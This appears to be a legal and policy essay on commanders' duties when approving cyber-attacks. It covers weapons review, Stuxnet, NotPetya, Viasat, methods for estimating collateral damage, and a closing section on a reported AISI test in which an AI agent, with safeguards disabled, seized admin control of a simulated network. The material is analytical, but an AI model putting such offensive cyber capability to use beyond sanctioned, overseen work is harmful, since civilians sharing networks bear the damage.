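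Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland have adapted the ICRC's guidance on legal reviews of new weapons into a nine-step process for autonomous cyber capabilities. Reviewers first examine how predictable and reliable the software is, how far it can adapt, what safeguards it has, and how it interacts with people and its surroundings. They then establish its normal or expected use and decide whether it is a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, that needs review. If it is, they check it against prohibitions on specific weapons and against general rules, such as the ban on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Where existing rules do not cover its expected use, they apply the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision based on principles of humanity and the public conscience. They also consider other international law, such as the law of neutrality, and the state's domestic law before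 writing their conclusion and legal advice.

The first step requires specialist knowledge, so a lawyer who cannot read the code needs someone who can. A more basic limit of the whole procedure is that reviewers examine normal use, not a particular attack. They might reasonably approve a tool for use against railway scheduling systems without knowing that one town has ten days' heating oil left. If the software updates itself, the version in use may also differ from the one they reviewed.

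Reviewers can also come under pressure to hurry. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be enough to review another version of a familiar jammer. The order does not cover cyber tools, and carrying out the technical step of Tattersall and Copeland's procedure on unfamiliar AI software would be hard in that time.

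### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-documented test of limits set before launch. The United States and Israel reportedly built it to damage the centrifuges at Natanz. Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec analyzed the code in their *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011).

The code was written to sabotage an unusually exact target configuration. It could infect an ordinary Windows computer, but its sabotage routine needed Siemens Step 7, the software engineers use to program industrial controllers. It then checked for a particular type of controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from one of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and be running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Few machines other than centrifuges run that fast. If everything matched, the code waited about two weeks, drove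 the motors too fast and later almost stopped them, and hid its changes from engineers who inspected the controller.

Stuxnet's designers also limited how it spread. A copy on a USB drive deleted itself after infecting three computers, and every copy was to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. But the three-computer limit did not apply when Stuxnet spread in other ways, including across local networks.

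Stuxnet's operators had only limited contact with it. Infected computers with internet access reported to two web addresses, from which the operators could send new instructions. Copies on the same local network could also pass updates to each other. But the computers that controlled the centrifuges probably had no internet access, so the designers put everything needed for the sabotage into the code itself, allowing it to work without the operators.

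A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010. By late September it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Defenders cut the operators off from the copies that could still report by redirecting the two web addresses those copies contacted. Stuxnet's expiry date was then almost two years away.

Accounts of how Stuxnet escaped differ. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that a programming error had let it onto an engineer's computer, which carried it out of Natanz and onto the internet. But Symantec's analysts used the record each copy kept of the machines it had passed through to trace about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. This suggests that the attackers deliberately infected those organisations as a way into the plant. If so, some spread to bystanders was part of the design. Each account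 could be true of a different version.

According to Sanger, President Obama asked his advisers whether to stop the programme. One briefer said that the Israelis had probably modified the code, and that the Americans did not know whether they had taken part. Obama let the attacks continue, and later versions temporarily disabled almost 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. If Sanger's sources were right, someone had released the weapon with different limits from those the president had approved.

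Stuxnet's limits on damage worked much better than its limits on spread. Its escape left many companies to remove it from their systems and let others obtain copies of the weapon, but nobody has publicly shown that it damaged machinery anywhere else. Experts disagree about whether the law of armed conflict would have applied to the attack. If it did, limiting the damage to an exact target configuration would probably have satisfied the rules on distinction and proportionality, judging by what is public. A commander should be wary of expecting the same from other tools. Stuxnet's designers evidently knew their target in great detail, and it was almost unique in the world and changed little for months, none of which is true of an attack on a shared commercial server.

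### Whether a human must do the weighing

Wood wants people to do the thinking before launch. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, makes the stronger claim that the law does not require a person to do it at all. Jensen, who belonged to both groups of Tallinn experts, argues that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not specify who or what must perform it. He sees no rule against letting software verify targets and weigh civilian harm if it could do so as well as a person. He thinks the legal standard should be the best application possible, not the best "humanly possible".

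He goes through the article clause by clause, arguing that verifying a target is partly a technical problem and that a state may not use software that cannot do it. Software must also be able to apply the proportionality rule and to cancel an attack based on evidence it receives or finds, and testers can check this ability. He answers the objection that nobody would then be accountable by replying that "those who plan or decide" includes the commanders who deploy the weapon and the people who develop and approve it. He cites Merel Ekelhof's example of a pilot who bombs through cloud. The pilot has not seen the target or analysed the law, and relies on the aircraft's computer and on the staff who checked the target beforehand.

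The ICRC takes the opposite view. In a 2019 paper that Jensen quotes, it argued that the rules require "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks, and that AI systems must be designed so that combatants can make those judgements. Governments were divided at the time. Greece and Germany thought the law required some human control. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said human control was a useful way to comply with the law but not an end in itself. Britain emphasised the combined effect of safeguards throughout a weapon's life.

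Jensen is right that Article 57 does not contain the words "human judgement". But his answer on accountability depends on reading "those who plan or decide" as people, and people who must answer for an analysis need some way to tell whether it was good. He relies on weapons review for this, although reviewers work before anyone has chosen the target and proportionality depends on the particular attack. He also quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who doubts that a system could learn proportionality, because it would need precisely labelled examples and the rule is vague by design. Jensen's argument shows that the law may let a machine judge proportionality if it is able to, but not that such a machine exists. Until one does, a commander has to make that judgement.

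### When someone should keep watching

The due-diligence reading of the duty of care leads to a position between these two. Under this reading, a force could lawfully launch autonomous software and leave it alone, but only if many conditions are met. Someone must have validated the military target, and the software must be able to identify it easily from technical data. The target must have no connection to civilian systems, and its surroundings must be stable enough for planners to be certain that the attack won't harm civilians. The software must be predictable, reliable and explainable, and it must suspend the attack in case of doubt. Some lawyers would say Stuxnet met these conditions, but few other attacks would, because soldiers and civilians share so much infrastructure.

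In all other cases, a person must keep some control while the software runs. The amount of control needed depends on the software, the type of attack and the surroundings.

| | Less control during the attack | More control during the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | It follows written rules, so people can predict what it will do | It uses AI to adapt, so someone must watch continuously and be able to stop it |
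| Type of attack | Planned, against a validated target: a person steps in to resolve doubts, update the estimate of harm or suspend the attack | Unplanned, such as an automatic counter-attack: a person must make the legal judgements throughout |
| Surroundings | Stable and already well understood | Complex and changing |

This scheme is more useful than a single rule for every weapon, but it requires the most human involvement in cases where people are least able to provide it. For example, it calls for human judgement throughout an automatic counter-attack against an intruder, which may last less than a second. The due-diligence reading partly deals with this problem by counting human control as a precaution only when it reduces the risk. If nobody could intervene in time, the force would need to slow the counter-attack down, restrict it to targets that someone had already checked, or abandon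 it.

Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, addresses the same problem by arguing that the need for speed makes the timing of precautions more flexible than in a physical attack. A force can map an adversary's network long before any exchange begins and use what it learns to train its software. It can have a second system monitor the one that acts. It can also reduce the damage afterwards by giving victims a patch, which is code that repairs the fault. Planners must also regularly review how the software has performed in the field.

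The watching system could react fast enough to be useful, provided it does not share the first system's blind spots. Patches are more doubtful. Margulies thinks they should reduce the harm counted against an attack in the proportionality assessment. That seems fair when a web server is down for an hour, but a patch does not help a patient who died while a hospital's computers were off. Releasing a patch also shows the enemy how the weapon works, so a commander who relies on one when approving an attack should find out whether the force would release it.

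### The American directive

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), the current version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, sets guidelines meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. It requires that trained operators can readily understand a weapon, that the weapon gives clear feedback on its status, and that operators have clear procedures for switching it on and off. The directive excludes cyber tools, although these requirements would suit them. Cyber tools are still subject to the law of armed conflict, and the Pentagon's law of war manual calls for legal review of weapons that use cyber capabilities.

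On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what the update should change. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the exclusion apparently still stands.

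CSIS wants the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. That would cover much more software, but not necessarily malware. The Pentagon would also have to remove the exclusion for cyberspace.

### What the commander still has to know

Good limits save the commander some work. If she has sound reasons to believe that a tool can act on only one machine, and that the worst it can do is stop the trains for two days, she does not need to know how it gets in. She can decide in advance and without hurry. Her staff may also be able to reuse the tested limits in later attacks, though they would have to check each new target.

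Other people then need to know what the commander has not had to learn. Someone must confirm the serial number, find out who else uses the addresses and judge whether the test network was realistic. The commander depends on these people as much as she would on an expert team. They may have finished their work months earlier and changed jobs, so there may be nobody left who remembers why the expiry date is a week away and not a day.

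An October 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) suggests that the earlier work is not always thorough. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different military AI tool. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the tools in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the tools after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about the Pentagon's guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Still, a commander could not safely assume that someone had dealt with a tool's risks before it reached her.

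Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among designers, commanders and operators, and gives operators the smallest share because they get tired, trust the machine too much and may be too slow to intervene. On this account, a commander can do more by setting good limits than an operator can by stopping the attack. Commanders need to understand the particular system's risks thoroughly, but they do not need to write code. Supporters of expert teams ask for similar working knowledge, but here the commander has to use it earlier.

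The commander cannot leave the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage to the designers, because they do not know how much advantage the attack will offer when it is launched. She also has to decide whether limits that suited one target suit another. At the rail yard, the tool could stay within every limit and still cause a collision by affecting the signals. To catch this, the commander would have to ask what the worst outcome could be even if every limit worked, and someone on her staff would have to know how the signals get their data.

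## How far the effects of a cyber-attack can be foreseen and checked

In the rail yard case, the staff could have found out where the signals get their data if someone had thought to ask. But nobody on the attacking side can learn some other facts about a target, at least until the attack is over. Technical skill helps a commander only when the facts can be learned, so its value depends on how far anyone can predict an attack's effects.

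### Why the effects are hard to see

*What Is Cyber Collateral Damage?* (Romanosky and Goldman, 2016) describes the five-step procedure that the US military uses for bombs. Planners identify the target, look for protected people and objects within range, estimate the harm to them, look for a weapon that would do less harm, and compare the remaining harm with the military advantage. *Collateral Damage from Offensive Cyber Operations* (Larsson, 2025) reports that US forces can train and certify people in the method in five days.

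Being "within range" of a weapon has no simple equivalent on a network. *A Collateral Effects Estimate Process for the Canadian Armed Forces* (Bellemore, 2020), a staff-college paper by a Canadian major, compares two ways of disabling the command posts of an air defence system. Planners who want to bomb the posts need to know the posts' size and the bomb's characteristics. For an attack through the network, they must understand hardware and software that the enemy bought over several generations, and find out whether civilians, neutrals or even friendly forces use the same connections.

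People design digital systems, so in theory an expert could work out how they interact. Romanosky and Goldman accept this but point out that real networks contain dependencies nobody anticipated. A dependency exists wherever one system needs another to work, as a hospital laboratory may need a login server in another city. An intruder who watches the traffic will probably notice that link because the laboratory uses it all day. But a link used only when something else fails may carry no traffic until the attack begins.

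A map of a network can also go out of date within days, because data centres routinely move virtual machines from one physical machine to another, sometimes automatically. More mapping would help, but it could reveal the planned attack. In the 2013 manual from the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, most of the experts thought that an attacker's need to protect its own forces and capabilities mattered only to whether mapping was feasible. On their view, a commander may skip mapping that would give the operation away, but cannot then treat the secrecy as a military gain that offsets harm to civilians. A minority thought that an attacker who skips mapping for this reason could count the protection of its forces and capabilities when weighing proportionality.

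### What commanders go by

For *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations*, Maathuis, Pieters and Van Den Berg (2019) interviewed eighteen military commanders from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States in 2016 and 2017, eight in one round and ten in another. They asked what the commanders needed to know to judge collateral damage and military advantage, and what they would do if that information did not arrive. The researchers also took part in two joint military exercises.

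The commanders had no particular method for assessing military advantage in military operations in general. They said that they and their staffs relied on "feeling, background, experience, common sense" and what they knew about the target. A commander who has seen many bridges bombed has some basis for a feeling about the next one, but few commanders have seen many cyber-attacks. According to Bellemore, the same research found that officers who understood cyber operations poorly tended to avoid them.

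Published research offers commanders little to use instead. Larsson searched five databases, got 716 results and found 74 relevant papers on collateral damage from cyber operations. Few of these tried to estimate the damage, and most of those attempts were heavily qualified. Writers on targeting did not even agree on definitions. *Distinction & Proportionality in Cyberwar* (2017), a law article, concluded that assessments were subjective and largely inconsistent because there was no established method. Armed forces may have better methods that they keep secret, but Bellemore, writing from inside one, said that Canada had no formal process for estimating the collateral effects of cyber operations.

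### A method in five phases

Maathuis and her colleagues designed a method for estimating the effects of a cyber-attack, modelled on the procedure for bombs so that officers would find it familiar. In the first phase, the staff identify the target and confirm that it is lawful. In the second, they study its structure, connections, hardware and software. They estimate the military advantage in the third phase and the unintended effects in the fourth. The unintended effects include collateral damage to civilians and what the researchers call military disadvantage, meaning unintended harm to allies, neutrals or the attackers themselves. In the last phase, the staff look for ways to reduce these effects, such as newer intelligence, a different tool or a different target. If nothing works, they recommend suspending or cancelling the operation.

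The staff describe each effect by its type and severity, and then place it on three scales.

| Scale | Steps |
| --- | --- |
| Spread | The target; the target's network; the country; the region; the world |
| Duration | Short, medium or long term, with bands running from under an hour to between one and three years |
| Probability | None (0%); low (up to 25%); moderate (25–50%); high (50–75%); very high (75–100%) |

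Nine military experts tried the method on a fictional case in June 2017, and four others helped to refine it in separate meetings. In the case, a country called Amdasia plans to fire a ballistic missile at the army headquarters in the capital of its enemy, Risian. An engineer working secretly for Amdasia has planted a flaw in Risian's missile defence software that makes an interceptor destroy itself soon after launch, probably over the edge of the capital.

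The experts rated the chance of civilian deaths or injuries as low to moderate. They expected the attack to fail if Risian updated the software. They judged the collateral damage acceptable or at least tolerable, and advised going ahead. They all agreed that a commander without enough information should not attack the target.

The exercise showed that officers could use the method and that it made them consider effects they might otherwise have left out, such as a dispute between Risian and the neutral country that supplied the software. It could not show whether their estimates were right, because the target country was imaginary and there was no real outcome to compare them with. The estimates were also imprecise. "Low to moderate" covers anything from just above zero to 50 per cent, and a commander might reasonably approve the attack at one end of that range and refuse it at the other.

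### Software that advises on proportionality

In *Decision support model for effects estimation and proportionality assessment for targeting*, Maathuis, Pieters and van den Berg (2020) turned these ideas into a computer program. By then they had interviewed forty commanders and studied five real operations, including Stuxnet. The program uses fuzzy logic, which lets a statement be partly true and so suits words such as "low" and "medium" that have no sharp boundary.

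In a category that begins at *a*, peaks at *m* and ends at *b*, a score *x* has a degree of membership of (*x* − *a*)/(*m* − *a*) between *a* and *m*, and (*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *m*) between *m* and *b*. In the part of the program that judges proportionality, "low" collateral damage runs from 0.19 to 0.43 and peaks at 0.31, while "medium" runs from 0.37 to 0.61 and peaks at 0.49. A score of 0.40 therefore belongs to both categories to the degree 0.25. The program applies the rules for both and combines the results into a single number.

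The model works in three layers. The first estimates the attack's effects from eleven facts, such as the type of weapon and the strength of the target's defences. The second sorts those effects into military advantage, military disadvantage and collateral damage. The third compares advantage with damage and advises whether the attack is disproportionate. Under one of its rules, an attack is disproportionate if the advantage is low, the collateral damage is high, and both affect only objects.

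Four experts tested the program in April 2019 on two invented cases. In one, terrorists plan to kill a president with a drone carrying three kilograms of explosive while he gives a speech in the centre of the capital. The proposed malware would make the drone fly at random so that it missed him. Three of the experts judged the malware attack disproportionate and one disagreed. The program's result matched the majority view. In the other case, terrorists have loaded a cargo ship with chemical agents, and the proposed cyber-attack would stop the ship refuelling by flooding a port's fuel pump station with network traffic. All four experts judged this cyber-attack proportionate, and the program gave the same result.

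Maathuis and colleagues reported this as an accuracy of 75 to 100 per cent, but those figures measure agreement among the experts and the program, not accuracy about the world. The experts had also supplied the program's input. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the two cases would have had a one in four chance of matching the majority both times. The researchers called the program a proof of concept and said it needed more data.

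A more basic limit is that someone must tell the program whether the target connects to other systems. That is often the hardest thing to find out, and a wrong answer would carry over into the program's advice. In the drone case, even a perfect map of the network would not have helped much, because the danger came from explosives straying over a city, which an officer with no technical training could have foreseen.

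The experts were arguably most useful when asked how to reduce the harm. For the drone, they suggested disrupting its data link, taking full control of it and flying it somewhere safe, or moving the speech. A commander who receives only a score would miss these alternatives.

### Harm to data and shared systems

The staff must decide what counts as harm before they estimate it. The method for bombs counts physical damage, but cyber-attacks far more often delete or alter data. Romanosky and Goldman give the example of an attack that wipes a company's entire customer or financial database. Because the attack causes no physical damage or injury, a planner using the method for bombs might record no collateral damage. In a longer article, *Understanding Cyber Collateral Damage*, Romanosky and Goldman (2017) argue that unintended effects on data alone can be collateral damage.

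Michael Schmitt, who edited the Tallinn Manual, describes a continuing debate over whether data is an "object" that the rules protect. The Tallinn experts agreed in 2013 that the loss of a system's function could sometimes count as damage to it, but that inconvenience, irritation, stress and fear did not. A commander can avoid much of this dispute by asking what people use the data for. Deleting a hospital's allergy records could kill patients, and their deaths would count whether or not the records are legally an "object".

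There is also disagreement over whether a commander attacking a system that soldiers and civilians share must count the loss of its civilian use. The military manuals of several countries, including the United States and Britain, treat the whole system as a military target. On that view, the commander must count harm to civilians outside the target but not the loss of the target's own civilian use. Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier of the University of Geneva reject this in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025). They point out that cyber-attacks usually cause harm by stopping people from using a system. In June 2024, for instance, an attack on the computers behind blood services at London hospitals led to 14 cases of "moderate" harm and one death. If the commander could ignore the loss of civilian use, the rule of proportionality would miss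 most of the harm that cyber-attacks cause.

### A server in a shared data centre

Suppose the enemy's army rents a server in a commercial data centre to schedule its ammunition deliveries. A hospital rents servers in the same building for patient records and blood-test results. Operators propose to corrupt the storage system that holds the army's data. They believe the hospital uses a different one but have not been able to confirm it. The staff might use Maathuis and her colleagues' scales to score the attack as follows.

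| Effect | Who suffers it | Spread | Duration | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The delivery schedule is lost | Enemy army | Target | 1 day to 1 week | Very high |
| Records and test results go offline | Hospital | Target's network | 1 hour to 1 day | Low |
| Delayed treatment injures or kills patients | Patients | One city | Permanent for some | Low |
| Spying on the army's orders ends | Attackers | Target | 1 to 6 months | High |

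Two of the entries for patients do not fit the scales. The scale for spread has no level between the target's network and the whole country, and the scale for duration stops at three years. The experts in 2017 had the same problem when they wrote "capital area" for the spread of civilian casualties and gave deaths and injuries a short to medium duration.

"Low" describes how likely the staff think it is that the hospital shares the army's storage system. If it does, its records will almost certainly go offline. One more piece of intelligence could therefore change "low" to "none" or "very high". A commander who treated "low" as a property of the attack, like the failure rate of a bomb fuse, might accept a risk that her staff could have removed in an afternoon.

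She should also ask for a narrower attack. The Tallinn experts considered a data centre with two military servers among civilian ones. An attacker could overheat the military servers by shutting down the cooling for the whole server farm. The experts concluded that this attack is unlawful, even if its civilian harm is proportionate, if it is technically feasible to shut down only the cooling for the clusters that contain the military servers. Here, the operators might be able to delete the army's files without touching the underlying storage system. The army could perhaps restore the files from a backup in six hours, so the attack would achieve less, but the hospital would be much safer.

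### The arithmetic of missed links

The storage system is only one way for the damage to reach the hospital. The two customers might also share power, cooling, a login service, backups or a network switch. Suppose the data centre has 20 dependencies that matter, and the analysts have a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so they have about a 64 per cent chance of missing at least one.

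If better analysts find each dependency with 99 per cent reliability, the chance of missing at least one falls to about 18 per cent. To bring it below 5 per cent, they would need more than 99.7 per cent reliability. In a larger network with 100 dependencies, analysts with 99 per cent reliability would still miss at least one about 63 per cent of the time. Extra skill therefore helps most on a small target that the force can study thoroughly.

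A missed link does not always cause harm. If only one missed link in ten led to civilian harm, the chance of harm in the 20-link case would be about 10 per cent at 95 per cent reliability and 2 per cent at 99 per cent. These figures assume that analysts miss each link independently of the others. Analysts who rely on one outdated map may instead miss no links on most targets and nearly all of them on a few. They would miss at least one link on fewer targets, but the failures would be much worse.

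A commander cannot tell from the briefing whether any of the target's dependencies have been missed, because a list of 19 looks just as complete as a list of 20. Even without technical training, she can roughly estimate how many are missing by having two teams map the target separately. Suppose one team finds 16 dependencies, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 16, or three quarters. If its 15 are also three quarters of all the dependencies, there are about 20 in total. The teams have found 19 between them, so they have probably missed about one. This method tends to underestimate the number missed, because a well-hidden dependency is hard for both teams to find.

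### How the law treats uncertain damage

The rule of proportionality applies to harm that the attacker "expected". The Tallinn experts wrote that such harm must be more than a mere possibility but need not be certain. Expected harm includes indirect effects. CCDCOE gives the example of an attack on a power grid that the attacker can reasonably expect to kill patients in an emergency ward. Expected harm does not include harm that nobody could have foreseen, such as the damage caused when someone unexpectedly carries malware into a civilian system on a portable drive.

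The experts disagreed about how to count harm that is possible but unlikely. According to paragraph 12 of their commentary on Rule 51, a minority wanted to discount such harm by its probability, so that less likely harm would need less military advantage to justify it. The majority thought that attackers must count damage in full if they reasonably expect it, and need not count it at all if they are merely speculating.

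Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of killing 20 hospital patients. The minority would treat this roughly like an attack that is certain to kill two. Under the majority's approach, the commander must weigh all 20 deaths if a reasonable commander would have expected them, and none otherwise. The manual does not specify how probable harm must be to count as expected rather than speculative. The method that Maathuis and her colleagues designed classes any probability from just above zero to 25 per cent as "low", so that category could include both expected and speculative harm.

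The minority's approach needs a probability, which the staff may have invented. It also lets a commander approve a small chance of a catastrophe, because multiplying the harm by a low probability makes it look modest. The majority's approach depends heavily on a vague line between speculative harm and harm that counts, and a commander who wants to attack has a reason to call the harm speculative. The duty to consider all reasonably available information limits this temptation but does not remove it.

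Undiscovered dependencies make the majority's approach even harder to apply. The data centre's staff could call harm through any particular undiscovered dependency pure speculation, since they have no evidence that it exists. Yet they also have good reason to think they have missed at least one. The commentary does not address whether a commander "expects" harm when she thinks it fairly likely but cannot say how it would happen. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that people who discuss these rules in the abstract tend to look for a threshold at which an attacker is "certain enough". That threshold is hard to apply to doubts about whether the list of dependencies is complete.

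The duty to take precautions covers indirect effects and applies whether or not the expected harm is excessive. A commander who suspects that her staff have missed an effect must therefore take practicable steps to reduce the harm, such as choosing a more narrowly targeted tool, even if no lawyer could say how to weigh that effect.

### Three attacks that spread

In 2008, American military specialists took down an online forum that extremists were using and accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. According to a 2010 *Washington Post* investigation, the Saudi government and the CIA had set up the forum to uncover plots, and the CIA wanted to keep it running. Commanders in Iraq believed that insurgents were using it to plan attacks on their troops, and they prevailed.

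The attackers seem to have been surprised by the wider disruption, since they had aimed at one forum and gained nothing from the other outages. Officials had argued about the operation beforehand, but the reported dispute was about losing a source of intelligence. Romanosky and Goldman ask whether anyone could have anticipated the outages, and whether forces have the resources to do the necessary mapping for every operation. Nobody has published enough about the forum's hosting to answer the first question, but a specialist would probably at least have asked what else shared its servers.

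NotPetya struck in June 2017. Russian military intelligence officers had hidden it in an update to M.E.Doc, accounting software that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Once inside a company, it spread automatically using stolen passwords and a weakness in Windows, and scrambled each computer's data beyond recovery. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine had connected those offices to their networks elsewhere, so NotPetya quickly spread to other countries.

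*Wired* reported in 2018 that the White House had put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. According to a 2020 American indictment, Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost systems used in cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week.

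These attackers were careless at best. The malware copied itself and had no mechanism to keep it within Ukraine. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that the back door in M.E.Doc collected the official identification number of each organisation it reached. The attackers could therefore have chosen their victims individually, but they released self-spreading malware instead. Kolb and Germanier regard a self-replicating virus that can reach civilian systems at random as inherently unlawful. A commander without special skill could have foreseen the danger by asking what would stop the malware from spreading.

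On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network owned by the American company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Viasat reported that the intruders got in through a badly configured remote-access device, reached the part of the network that managed the modems, and sent commands that overwrote data in the modems' memory. The attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to 5,800 wind turbines, although the turbines kept running.

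This attack falls between the other two. The malicious commands did not spread by themselves and left the satellite undamaged. But KA-SAT served customers across Europe, so anyone planning to disable so many of its modems should have expected to cut off people outside Ukraine. The attackers either accepted this or did not check. The turbines may have surprised them, since a list of modems would not necessarily show that some connected wind farms to a control centre. A telecommunications specialist might have missed that, but someone who knew the German energy industry might have thought of it.

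Some writers think fear of such cases is exaggerated. Bellemore quotes Giorgio Bertoli and Lisa Marvel, who argued in 2017 that people overestimated the risk because cyberspace is complex, and that attackers can control how their tools behave. The political scientist Joshua Rovner similarly concluded that fear of "extensive and lasting collateral damage" need not deter officials. A reply in War on the Rocks welcomed the data behind his view but warned that "incomplete numbers lie", since states hide much of what they do. The three cases partly support Bertoli and Marvel, because NotPetya would not have done most of its damage without self-spreading code. But attackers who control their tool still do not control what people have connected to its target, as the forum and turbine cases show.

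### Checking afterwards

Forecasts would improve with practice if forces could reliably measure what their attacks did. Operation Glowing Symphony, the American attack on ISIS media in 2016, shows how far this is possible. In its internal assessments, including reviews after 30 and 120 days, Cyber Command judged that it had successfully contested ISIS in the information domain. It also recorded difficulty storing the large amount of data its operators had taken. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published the assessments in January 2020 with many passages blacked out.

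The organisation that ran the operation was also the one that judged it a success, and outsiders cannot tell from the published passages whether it harmed civilians who shared servers with ISIS. The earlier missions spared neighbouring files, which is reassuring about direct effects but weaker evidence about effects that might have appeared later or elsewhere.

Bellemore stresses that second- and third-order effects can emerge long after an attack, so he wants staffs to keep monitoring its spread, duration and severity, using the estimate they prepared beforehand. This monitoring is harder when the attack has cut off the attackers' own access.

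Harm to patients is especially hard to trace. After the London attack of 2024, a hospital trust took about a year to confirm that a delayed blood-test result had contributed to a patient's death. The trust had the patient's records and could interview the staff. An enemy's cyber command would have had no such access, and could in good faith have recorded the attack as harmless.

Even the military effect of a cyber-attack can be misjudged at first. Soon after the Viasat attack, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cyber official, described it as a huge loss in communications. He later explained that the armed forces had used the satellite link mainly as a backup. The attackers disabled the modems, as they presumably intended, but gained less than outsiders thought.

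When the staff record their forecasts before the launch, they can also note which signs would confirm or refute them and who will look for those signs. For the data centre, they might check whether ammunition still arrives on time and whether ambulances start taking patients to other hospitals. If ambulances are diverted, somebody must have the authority to help restore the hospital's systems, because otherwise the findings would only help in planning the next attack.

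### When to narrow or refuse an attack

Specialists can find out much of what a commander doesn't know about the tool, and a commander with their skills can find out some of it herself. Foreseeing the effects of an attack on the data centre also requires knowledge of hospitals, as the KA-SAT attack required knowledge of wind farms. Software skills don't provide that knowledge, but somebody usually has it, and a good staff can find that person.

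Expertise helps much less when a backup link carries no traffic until something fails, when a network changes after it was last examined, or when nobody can map a closed system without revealing the attack. Experts also cannot predict with much confidence how people will cope. One hospital may switch smoothly to paper records while another cancels surgeries. In these cases, an expert can tell the commander that the answer is unknown. This is useful because a less skilled adviser might give her a confident guess, but she still has to make the same decision.

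The commander could make that decision by assuming that the staff have missed one important link. In the data centre example, she would suppose that the hospital shares something with the army's server and that the attack takes the hospital's records offline for a day. If the military advantage would still justify the attack, and the staff have taken every practicable precaution, she can approve it. If the advantage would not justify it, she should narrow or delay the attack so that a missed link could do less harm. The operators might delete only the army's files, or wait until they have a tested way to restore the hospital's data.

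A commander should refuse to approve an attack if its worst plausible result would be excessive and the staff cannot narrow the attack enough to prevent that. She should also refuse if nobody can say what the target is, or if the tool spreads by itself and nothing reliable stops it. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a plan to attack Iraq's banking system because it feared collateral damage, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Cyber War Could Cause Global Collateral Damage* (Goldman, 2009). Bankers might have been able to describe some of the links between Iraqi banks and the rest of the world, but hardly anyone could have promised to know them all.

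Refusing a cyber-attack can also lead to deaths if the commander orders an air strike instead. The Tallinn experts read the duty of precaution as requiring attackers to consider both cyber and conventional weapons. A bomb on the data centre would almost certainly destroy the hospital's servers and might kill the technicians on the night shift. The malware could still be the better choice, even though the commander's staff could predict its effects far less accurately than the bomb's.

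## What changes when AI agents carry out the operation and advise on it

In the data centre example, people mapped the network, chose the malware and told the commander what they did not know. AI agents can now do much of this work. A commander may soon have to approve an attack for which agents mapped the network and wrote the tool, and another agent drafted the estimate of civilian harm. Her specialists would check as much of the agents' work as they had time for.

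### What agents can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in, and the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken it. The newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A third, older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

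The researchers told the models to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave them no further help. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a force could afford to run hundreds of agents at once.

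The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside. The network also had no real users, so the models never had to work out who would be harmed if they shut it down. The result is strong evidence that agents can do the work of operators and tool developers, but it provides little evidence about whether they can predict harm to civilians.

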